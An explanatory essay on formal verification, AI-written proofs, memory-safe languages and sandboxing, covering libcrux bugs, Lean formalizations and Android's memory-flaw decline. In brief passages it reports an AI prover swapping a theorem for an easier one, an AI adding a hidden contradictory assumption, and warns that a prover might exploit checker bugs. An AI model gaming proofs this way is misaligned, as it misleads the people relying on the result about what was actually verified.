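Most people who use verified software get it through a web browser. Firefox and Linux both include code from HACL\*, a verified library of cryptographic functions. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews the library's record over nine years. Bhargavan helped create the library and now works at Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography.

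HACL\*'s developers write and prove their code in a language called F\*, and tools turn 245,000 lines of it into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Another 1,800 lines of C, little more than 1% of the total, handle differences between platforms and have no proof. The developers twice found an error in a specification they had been proving the code against, but users found bugs in the unproven lines more often.

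Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, includes the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting number on different computers (Symbolic Software, *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, 2026). Some Arm processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses for SHA-3, a standard method of scrambling data. On those processors libcrux ran substitute code that had not been proved correct. That code passed the wrong arguments, so computers could fail to agree on a key or reject each other's signatures. Bhargavan acknowledges that he introduced the bug, in code that never ran on the machines he tested.

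On February 12, 2026, he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and said he would be very interested in one that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software (2026) published three the same day. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code and four were in the specifications and proofs.

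Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which was by then in a public dispute with Cryspen. But the flaws are specific enough for others to check, and Symbolic Software reports that Cryspen adopted several of its fixes after first rejecting them.

### What a proof leaves to attackers

The *trusted computing base* is everything that has to be right for a guarantee to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, any device that can write directly to memory, about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Proof tools belong on such a list too. Cryspen uses Hax to translate its Rust code into a form that F\* can check, and according to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), Hax has structural gaps.

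An attacker of a verified system has to look for a weakness in this base or for harm that the specification does not rule out. The failures in CompCert, HACMS and the cryptographic libraries came from unproved code, missing properties, wrong specifications, and hardware that behaved differently from the model.

Unproved code contains ordinary bugs that attackers can find with the usual methods. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter would silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse old values. Like reusing a one-time pad, this could reveal the difference between two messages. In another case, the verified decryption code correctly reported an invalid message, but the unproved code around it then crashed, so an attacker could stop the program with one bad message.

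Proving the rest still helps the defender, because testers and reviewers can concentrate on a small area. But attackers can concentrate on it too, and in HACL\* they would know to start with the 1,800 lines.

**Missing properties** leave an attacker free to exploit anything the specification omits. A program can meet a specification of its output and still reveal a secret through its running time. Several implementations of Kyber, the scheme behind ML-KEM, had such a flaw, called KyberSlash. They divided secret numbers, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers.

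According to slides from the OpenSSL Conference, researchers found KyberSlash while verifying libcrux, because they were also checking that no secret affected the program's timing. However, they checked the source code, and a compiler can reintroduce such a leak. seL4's proof of confidentiality leaves out timing. Verifiers can add properties one at a time, but they can't prove that the list is complete. More intelligent attackers might therefore benefit, since they could think of side effects nobody had considered.

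**Wrong specifications** are in one way worse than missing ones, because the program then reliably does the wrong thing and has a valid proof. The vehicle that hit obstacles in HACMS is an example. In libcrux, the specification of the ML-KEM step that expands compressed numbers contained a wrong constant, so a proof that code matches that specification does not show that the code follows the published standard.

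No proof can establish that a specification captures what people want, since their wishes are not defined mathematically. But a specification is usually shorter than the code, so people can review it more thoroughly. They can also test it and prove further properties of it. For example, the later seL4 proofs showed that the abstract specification keeps programs from interfering with each other.

An attacker can still exploit **unmodeled hardware** behavior, where the real machine differs from the one in the proof. CompCert's PowerPC bugs arose because its model set no limit on a number that the processor stores in 16 bits. The bugs did little harm because the assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the faulty instructions. In May 2026 RustSec (2026), a database of flaws in Rust software, listed a less visible fault in libcrux. Hand-written Arm code tested 32 bits of a register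 when only eight had a defined value, so it could produce the wrong output.

A wrong description of the hardware can also undermine the proof itself. Developers often describe a processor instruction in an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that one such axiom misdescribed multiplication on Intel processors, which made the proofs that relied on it unsound.

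Monniaux and Boulmé show that a single typo can undermine a proof. Suppose a developer means to assume that some whole number, zero or greater, is less than 10, but types "less than 0". No such number exists, so the assumption is a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. A checker that works properly will then accept a proof that a broken program is correct.

Other attacks bypass the software's logic. seL4's guarantees no longer hold if a malicious device overwrites the kernel's memory or someone tampers with the processor. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and did not give its attackers physical access to the vehicles.

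People can also misjudge what a proof covers. In HACMS, Draper found that some users of the verification tools believed they had guarantees that the tools did not provide. Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented which parts they had proved, and in how they reran the proofs when the code changed.

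## How AI changes the cost of proofs

Verification has been rare mainly because it takes so much work. The seL4 team spent 20 person-years verifying 10,000 lines of code. Even for CompCert, which took less work, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny is a programming language that automates much of the proving, but its users still have to supply hints when the automation gets stuck, and most developers have never learned the logic needed to write them. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs far faster than any team of specialists had, and deciding what to prove now takes the most work.

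### Why an unreliable prover is good enough

Language models make mistakes that can go unnoticed for years in ordinary code, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann therefore calls proof writing one of the best uses for these models.

Suppose a model gets a proof step right only 5% of the time. After 60 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is correct, and the checker finds it automatically. Without a checker, a person might have to read all 60.

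Proofs also weaken Saghir's reason for expecting AI to improve faster at offense, which was that developers can easily score an exploit but not an "all clear". Once someone has stated a property precisely, a computer can score an "all clear" for that property by checking the proof.

A defender can use a prover that an attacker might have tampered with, given some precautions. One is to fix the statement in advance, since a prover may swap it for an easier one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, mentions in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026) that a small proof-writing model once did this to him. Another is to check the proof in a sandbox. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, opened one AI-written proof this way because the code could in theory have deleted his files, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

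### Two very long proofs

Buzzard had opened a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard had a five-year grant to rewrite the proof for Lean, a proof checker like Coq. Dozens of Claude agents started the same job on August 7, 2026, and finished on August 17.

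Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a proof with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which took about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output. That is roughly 460 tokens per line, so most of the output probably went into planning and failed attempts. If tokens cost $50 per million, the output would cost $300,000.

Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which and stored each statement separately from its proof. Many agents could then work in parallel. Humans gave only occasional instructions about what to do next.

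In October the company Axiom Math finished a larger formalization, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, one of which required the team to use a different argument.

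The Fermat agents wrote more than a million lines a day, over twice the length of all the seL4 proofs in 2014. But AI-written proofs may be wordier than human ones, and most of the Fermat proof is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

### Proofs about real software

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the project began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The project converted these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover a number of inputs with more than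 150 million digits, while a fuzzer might try billions of inputs.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, running on a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other processors, so they run different machine code. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, but for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard.

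*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof has over three million lines. Five months earlier, Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, had called a joint project to verify Signal a "moonshot".

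Lean FRO also gives one of the few comparisons with human effort. It concerns the borrow checker for Move, a blockchain language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that controls how a program shares data. Proving this one correct took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it, so AI made the work four or five times faster. That is much less dramatic than the Fermat result, though people were more closely involved.

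A failed proof attempt can still be useful. Category Labs tried to prove that C++ code in its software for running the Monad blockchain was correct. Its *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs when asked to review the code but found them when asked to prove it correct. A reviewer can overlook a faulty line, but a proof that depends on that line can't be completed, as happened with the midpoint proof.

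Other projects write the code and the proof together. One of them, evm-asm, is a project to build a fast version of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs Ethereum's programs, directly in RISC-V machine instructions. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 of these instructions, which are tedious to read and easy to get wrong. The specification is one line of arithmetic that adds the numbers and keeps the last 256 bits. Because the proof shows that the instructions match the specification, developers can make the code faster while people read only the specification. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Yoichi Hirai describes approving AI-written proofs on his phone and producing 200 to 600 changes a day.

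Benchmark scores have also risen. The company Logical Intelligence reports that its *Aleph Prover* solved every problem in Verina, a benchmark for verified code, while a rival system, Aristotle, solved 96.8%. Benchmarks like Verina are now too easy to distinguish the best provers. On 100 tasks from real software, Aleph solved 94%, Aristotle 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%.

### How far mathematics is a guide to software

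Success in mathematics shows that AI can manage millions of lines of dependent reasoning, which verifying large programs also requires. Most proofs about programs are easier in that they need fewer deep ideas, although they take more patience with special cases. But the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had the advantage of knowing it was true and having a human proof to follow. A program may contain a bug, and then it can't be proved correct until someone fixes it.

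The greatest difference is in how hard the statement is to check. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and a program confirmed that the version Claude proved matches the one in Mathlib. Even one line can contain a mistake. Buzzard gives the example of a version that doesn't exclude zero, which nobody could prove because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false.

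Software specifications get less of this protection, because many mistakes make them easier to satisfy. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (Liang, 2026) reports that Claude helped write lean-zip, a compression program, in about 660 sessions. The program's central theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything.

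### What stays expensive

Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Someone has to decide whether items must come out in order, whether the program may run out of memory, and which steps other parts can interrupt before anyone can prove the queue correct.

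If an AI reads existing code and describes it in Lean, the proof applies only to the description, which may be wrong. Researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for grammar but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

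Defenders can avoid this problem by proving properties of the machine code itself, as the Anthropic and DeepMind projects did. This requires an accurate model of the processor, but the same model works for every program that runs on it. The security firm Zellic has done this for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, but that users no longer have to trust a compiler.

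Someone also has to run the checker and trust the result. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a false proof only a few lines long, which Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code that runs it. When the operation looked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the definition gave empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Those two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

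The false proof worked only because it made Lean trust compiled code, not because of a fault in Lean's kernel. A command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this, and Lean's developers fixed the problem completely within five days. But Buzzard mentions a separate bug that did affect Lean's soundness, and there may be more. Trail of Bits found its bug with the help of an AI model, so a capable prover under pressure to succeed might find one too. Running the proof through several independently written checkers would help, since a false proof would then have to get past all of them.

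### Who checks the specification

AI can write specifications, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked AI systems to translate a deliberately wrong inference into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) One system added the assumption that x is a whole number without mentioning it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and the false conclusion becomes provable. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of advanced mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning.

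AI reviewers also cannot fully replace human ones. When language models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, some accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. If two judges erred independently, together they would miss only a sixteenth, but different models may well overlook the same failures, just as they tend to find the same bugs.

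Buterin proposes stating what a program should do in several different ways and having a computer check that they agree. A developer can prove that a fast program matches a slow, readable one, and ask ten friends to list properties it should have. If a property fails, either the program or the property is wrong, and a person has to work out which. But Buterin accepts that ten versions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

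People can also make specifications easier to check. Hirai suggests in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (2026) that developers use programming languages whose rules fit on a few pages rather than tens of thousands. Anyone interested could then compare the formal definitions with what they know of the language.

### A verified core or a spending race

Buterin expects software to divide into a small, secure core and less secure outer parts, which run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. He doesn't expect developers to verify all of it. The core would include at least part of the operating system's kernel and, in his view, Ethereum and eventually much hardware. Developers would use AI to make the core safer, not to add features to it. A bug in an outer part might still do some damage there, but the core would protect the user's money and personal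 data.

Buterin thinks verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. His example is a STARK, a short cryptographic proof that someone ran a long calculation correctly. The software is very complex, but its main security property can be stated in one sentence: if a STARK passes the check, the stated result is correct unless someone has broken the underlying cryptography. A word processor has no such short description, and in his scheme it would be one of the outer parts.

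Buterin was replying partly to a much bleaker view. Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. "You win by paying more," he writes, as in cryptocurrencies whose miners compete by using computing power. He cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, at about $12,500 per attempt, and models kept making progress as the institute let them use more tokens. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July 2026 the best models were succeeding in six or seven of ten attempts.

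This experiment shows that attackers who spend more get further against a fixed target. It doesn't show how much harder the target would have been if a defender had searched it first. The programmer antirez objects that repeated runs of one model eventually stop finding new bugs, and the limit becomes the model's intelligence. He contrasts this with cryptocurrency mining, where enough work always succeeds. He cites a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when three separate facts about the code are combined, and says weaker models never find the connection however long they run. He expects whoever gets the better model first to win. The results from Paina and colleagues fall between the two views, because extra spending on one model kept turning up more bugs, but with diminishing returns.

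Both Breunig and antirez describe a contest in which the defender must keep up with the attacker. With a valid proof, the defender pays only once per version. Suppose the first proof of a program costs $1 million and each of four updates a year costs $50,000. After the first version, the defender pays $200,000 a year, whether attackers spend $100,000 or $100 million looking for the flaws the proof rules out. Under Breunig's rule, the defender's yearly bill would rise from $100,000 to $100 million. Proof is therefore cheaper than searching for flaws if many people want to attack the program, but more expensive if few do.

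The difference between searching and proving grows as AI improves. When a stronger model appears, a defender who relies on searching has to search the same code again, because the new model may find flaws the old one missed. A valid proof doesn't need repeating, and the new model may make the next one easier to produce. Everyone who runs the same version of the code can rely on the same proof. Breunig sees a similar benefit in open-source software, whose users can share the cost of searching.

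The cost of verifying each new version depends on what changes. If developers only make the code faster, the specification stays the same and nobody has to review it again, so AI can do nearly all the work. If they add a feature, people have to decide what it should do and check that the specification describes it correctly. A program that gains features every week could therefore cost more to keep verified than its owners are willing to pay, even if the proofs were free.

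The contest remains a race wherever the proofs don't reach, including the outer parts.

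## Memory-safe languages: removing a class of bug before the program runs

A memory-safe language prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not, a property every program should have. A full proof of correctness needs a specification that people write for one program, but a language's designers choose this property once, and the compiler and supporting software enforce it for everyone who uses the language. This comes close to Anderson's hope for a compiler that would eliminate a common kind of memory error everywhere.

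### Two memory errors

The languages C and C++ leave programmers to keep track of memory themselves. This C code sets aside eight bytes for a name and then copies in whatever the user typed:

```c
char name[8];
int is_admin = 0;
strcpy(name, input);
```

The copying function doesn't check whether the text fits. If the user types 12 characters, the last few land in the memory after `name`. If the compiler put `is_admin` there, its value is no longer zero, and the program may treat the user as an administrator. Programmers call this a *buffer overflow*. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives a version in which an overlong password overwrites the flag that records whether the password was right. Reading past the end can also do harm. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let attackers read private data from a widely used encryption library, because the library didn't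 check a length that the attacker supplied.

The other common error is a *use-after-free*:

```c
char *note = malloc(16);   /* ask for 16 bytes */
free(note);                /* give them back */
char *key = malloc(16);    /* often the same 16 bytes */
note[0] = 'X';             /* may change key */
```

The second line frees those 16 bytes, but `note` still holds their address. If the next request gets the same bytes, writing through `note` changes `key`. An attacker who controls what the program writes there may be able to replace something more useful, such as the address of the code the program will run next.

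### How a language blocks them

Memory-safe languages stop overflows with bounds checks. The program stores the length of each list and compares every position with that length before reading or writing. If the position is outside the list, the program stops or reports an error. These checks happen while the program runs, although the compiler can leave out any that it can prove will always succeed.

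Java, Python and Go prevent use-after-free with a garbage collector, code that runs alongside the program and frees memory only when nothing refers to it any more. The collector takes time and extra memory, so operating system developers have mostly stayed with C and C++.

Rust does without a collector. Each piece of memory has one owner, a variable, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. The compiler rejects any later use:

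```rust
let note = String::from("hello");
drop(note);              // frees the memory
println!("{note}");      // compile error
```

Other parts of the program can *borrow* the memory without owning it. At any moment there can be many borrowers that only read or a single one that writes, and no borrower may outlast the owner. These rules catch errors that are harder to see:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![90, 85];
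let first = &scores[0];  // borrows from the list
scores.push(70);         // compile error
println!("{first}");
```

Adding a third score may force the program to move the list to a larger block and free the old one. `first` would then point to freed memory. The compiler rejects the program before it can run.

This is a limited form of proof. Programmers don't have to write a specification for each program, and the types and borrowing marks they write anyway serve as hints. The compiler checks one function at a time, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the program's length. The seL4 proofs, by comparison, were many times longer than the code. The Rust compiler also rejects some safe programs, as Rice's theorem implies it must. For instance, a list in which each item points to both its neighbors is awkward to write because no item has a single obvious owner.

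### What the change has achieved

For years, memory errors accounted for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in products such as Microsoft Windows and Google Chrome, according to Wallach. The security company ThreatDown gives the same share for serious security bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. The yearly counts below come from The Hacker News (2025), ThreatDown and Google (2024). The latest share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

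| Year | Memory flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | | below 20% |

The figures for 2019 and 2024 imply that Android's non-memory flaws rose from about 70 to about 114, so the decline in memory flaws was not part of a general improvement.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it. But if later searches found 50 flaws in the same code, its flaw density would still be a hundred times lower.

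The protection also adds little work for developers. Android developers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and they undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) graded the evidence for 15 proposed defenses against AI bug finding and rated only memory-safe languages "strong". It adds that nobody has tested any of the 15 against attackers who use AI.

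### Why the total fell while old code stayed

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and Google had left most of the old code alone. Its explanation is that flaws in unchanged code become rarer with age, because people keep finding and fixing them while nobody adds new ones. If a flaw survives for L years on average, the share still present after t years is

e^(−t/L)

Google's data from Android and Chromium suggest that L, the average lifetime of a flaw, is about 2.5 years, which would give new code 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A broader study of open-source software implies a slower decline, with a ratio of 3.4 over the same period.

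Suppose developers have long added 1,000 memory flaws a year and others find just as many. If all new code is suddenly memory-safe, the number found falls to about 135 a year after five years and 18 after ten, even if nobody rewrites any old code. In practice, teams switch gradually. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch, and the number of flaws still fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code grew.

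Actual bugs do not follow the formula exactly. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* describes an analysis of about 125,000 records of bugs of all kinds, which went unnoticed for 2.1 years on average. Under the formula, people would have found half of them within about 1.5 years and 91% within five. They actually found half within 0.7 years, but only 86.5% within five. Most bugs are found sooner than the formula predicts, while a minority last much longer. The data understate that minority because they leave out bugs that no one has found yet.

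### Whether AI's old bugs change the picture

In 2026 AI models began to find that minority of long-lived flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg and the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that antirez cited. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports another in the Linux kernel. Niels Provos, who wrote the OpenBSD code in 1998 and reviewed it himself, takes the flaw's survival as evidence of how much careful human review misses (*The day after the zero-days*, 2026).

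A few striking cases can't show whether old code is worse than people thought. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a bug's age doesn't indicate how severe it is or how hard it was to find. The OpenBSD flaw let a remote attacker crash the machine, but Carlini and colleagues expect the FFmpeg flaw to be hard to exploit.

Lbath and colleagues, who have broader data, found that from July to October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase reflects a rise in reports of bugs of all ages, and the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. However, outside the Linux kernel, only 2 to 3% of the records show a bug's age.

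If these records are typical, old code is still safer than new code, but both contain more flaws than anyone had counted. Suppose people believed that new code had 1,000 flaws per million lines and five-year-old code had 135, and AI then showed that both figures should be three times as high. Developers should still start by writing new code in Rust, because most flaws would otherwise appear there. But the old code would have 405 flaws per million lines, so leaving it alone would be riskier than it had seemed.

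AI could also help remove old flaws faster, if defenders fix what it finds. Lbath and colleagues see no sign yet that the supply of these flaws is running out. Memory flaws were also already falling as a share of Android's flaws before most of the AI surge. *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that one monthly update in November 2026 fixed 216 Android flaws of all kinds, compared with a total of about 150 that Google's figures imply for all of 2024.

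### Unsafe code and other gaps

Some programs have to do things that the compiler can't check, such as writing to a particular hardware address. Rust allows this inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for following the rules. Java and Python also provide ways to access raw memory. Memory-safe programs also call older libraries written in C, and a memory error there can corrupt the whole program. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) therefore limits Rust's guarantee to programs with no unsafe code in their own code or their dependencies.

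Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw of this kind in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. The monitor was in production use and written in a memory-safe language, but such a program has to handle raw memory. An error in one unsafe operation let a malicious customer write outside the permitted area, into the host computer's memory. An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host. The model did not manage to build an exploit that did more, although the flaw might serve as one step in a longer attack. Carlini and colleagues withheld the project's name because the flaw was still unfixed.

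Unsafe code makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, and has done much less damage than its critics expected. If those lines were as prone to memory flaws as Android's C and C++ have been, they would contain about 200, but Google has found one, an overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. Vander Stoep suggests this is because reviewers look harder at unsafe blocks and most of Rust's checks still apply inside them. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden zones, so the overflow caused a crash and would have been impossible to exploit. As with the unproved code in HACL\*, though, attackers can also use the `unsafe` label to decide where to look.

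A memory-safe program can still crash. In the OpenBSD flaw, an arithmetic overflow led the kernel to write through a null pointer. Safe Rust would have prevented that write, but a Rust program that is written to require a value stops abruptly when there is none. Wallach notes that this kind of crash caused an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as letting one customer open another's account, or SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. But developers can sometimes remove these errors as a class too. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor describes an old program whose database queries were all open to SQL injection. His team moved every query to one safe function and added an automatic check that rejected any other method.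 This fixed thousands of flaws in a week or two and stopped them from coming back. Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, thinks similar measures could address six of the ten leading causes of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit in 2025.

### Translating old C into Rust with AI

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting old code by hand costs $1,000 a line, or $1 trillion for a billion lines. He manages TRACTOR, a DARPA program that aims to translate C into Rust automatically and match the quality of code written by a skilled Rust developer. Six teams started work in June 2025.

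Older translators work by fixed rules and produce verbose, unsafe Rust, according to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, a description of one team's project. Their output behaves like the original C but has the same memory errors. Language models can write safe, readable Rust, but it may behave differently from the C. Wallach thinks producing evidence that the two programs are equivalent is harder than translating the code. Old programs often lack good tests, and the C code may be the only full description of what they should do.

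*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) shows how weak that evidence has been. Hassnain ran the published translations from 11 AI translators and their C originals on the same inputs, and counted a difference only where the C had a well-defined result. All 11 translators had released faulty translations. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the two programs on an input that would expose the fault.

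One C function computed n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation computed n². For n = 3, the answers are 15 and 9. A verification tool passed the translation because an error in the test's setup kept it from reaching the comparison. Even without that error, the test would have tried only 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree.

ACTOR, a system tested on a collection of DARPA programs, had defects in 36 of the 149 translations that Hassnain examined. About half of its defects involved reading numbers, because Rust's usual method rejects a number with a leading space, which C's accepts. Several of the 11 systems date from 2024 and used older models, so current models probably make fewer mistakes. Hassnain's tests missed some of the bugs he planted to check the tests, so the true number of defects is probably higher than he found.

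A faulty translation into safe Rust still has no memory errors. It replaces flaws that might let an attacker take over the machine with mistakes that may matter less, though they may also make the program reject a valid payment. AI-written proofs that the new program behaves like the old one could help, but matching it would also preserve the old program's logic errors. Lbath and colleagues report that language models have so far translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust, far fewer than an operating system contains.

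### Memory tagging

Hardware can protect some old C and C++ programs without a rewrite. With memory tagging, the processor gives each block of memory a small number, or tag, and puts the same tag in the pointer to that block. If a program uses a pointer whose tag doesn't match, the processor halts the program. This catches many overflows. It also catches many uses of freed memory if the system changes a block's tag when freeing it.

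Google's Pixel phones support tagging, as do the iPhone 17 and Apple's M5 Macs. Provos credits Dino Dai Zovi with observing that people may replace their devices faster than programmers can rewrite the world's C and C++ code. But computers without the hardware get no benefit, and the flaws stay in the program.

Tags in these systems have four bits, so there are 16 possible values. If tags are random, a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, and an attacker who can try 20 times has a 72% chance of at least one match. Each failure halts the program and may alert the defender. But the defender can't lengthen a tag as easily as a cryptographic key, because the tag's length is built into the processor.

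Attackers can also look for errors that tagging doesn't catch. In 2026, security researchers working with Claude Mythos Preview combined two vulnerabilities to gain full control of an M5 Mac from an ordinary user account, even though tagging was on in its kernel.

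## Sandboxing: making one bug insufficient

Safe languages and memory tagging are meant to stop an attacker from taking over a program. Sandboxing is designed on the assumption that someone will eventually succeed, and it limits what the attacker gains. It relies on least privilege, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, under which each program gets only the powers it needs. A program that decodes an image, for example, only needs to read one file and return the pixels. If the system blocks all its other requests, an attacker who takes it over can't open the user's other files or send them anywhere.

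### Kinds of isolation

The most common sandbox is a restricted process. An operating system gives each process, or running program, its own memory, which other processes normally can't read. A process must request anything else, such as a file or a network connection, from the kernel, and a sandbox makes the kernel deny most of these requests. The defender has to trust the kernel, which is usually a very large program.

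A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. An attacker who takes over that operating system controls only the virtual machine, and needs a second flaw, in the monitor program that runs it, to reach the real computer. Nearly everything in the public cloud runs in virtual machines, according to Carlini and colleagues.

WebAssembly is a format for running untrusted code inside another program, such as a browser. The code gets one block of memory and can't read or write outside it. It can call only the functions the surrounding program provides, so code given no function for opening files can't open any. The defender has to trust the software that translates WebAssembly into machine instructions.

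In a *capability system*, a program needs what Saltzer and Schroeder call an "unforgeable ticket" for each thing it uses. On most computers, a program that Alice starts can open any file Alice can, but in a capability system it can open only the files it holds tickets for. The seL4 kernel works this way.

### What an attacker in one browser tab can't reach

A browser constantly runs untrusted code. Chrome does this in *renderer* processes, which turn a website's code into a page on the screen. A more privileged browser process handles sensitive data such as saved passwords.

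At first the sandbox mainly protected the computer from the web. Several websites could share a renderer, so an attacker who took over that renderer might read the user's bank page. In 2018 Chrome introduced Site Isolation on desktop computers, limiting each renderer to pages from one site. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the sandbox protects files and devices, while Site Isolation protects other websites.

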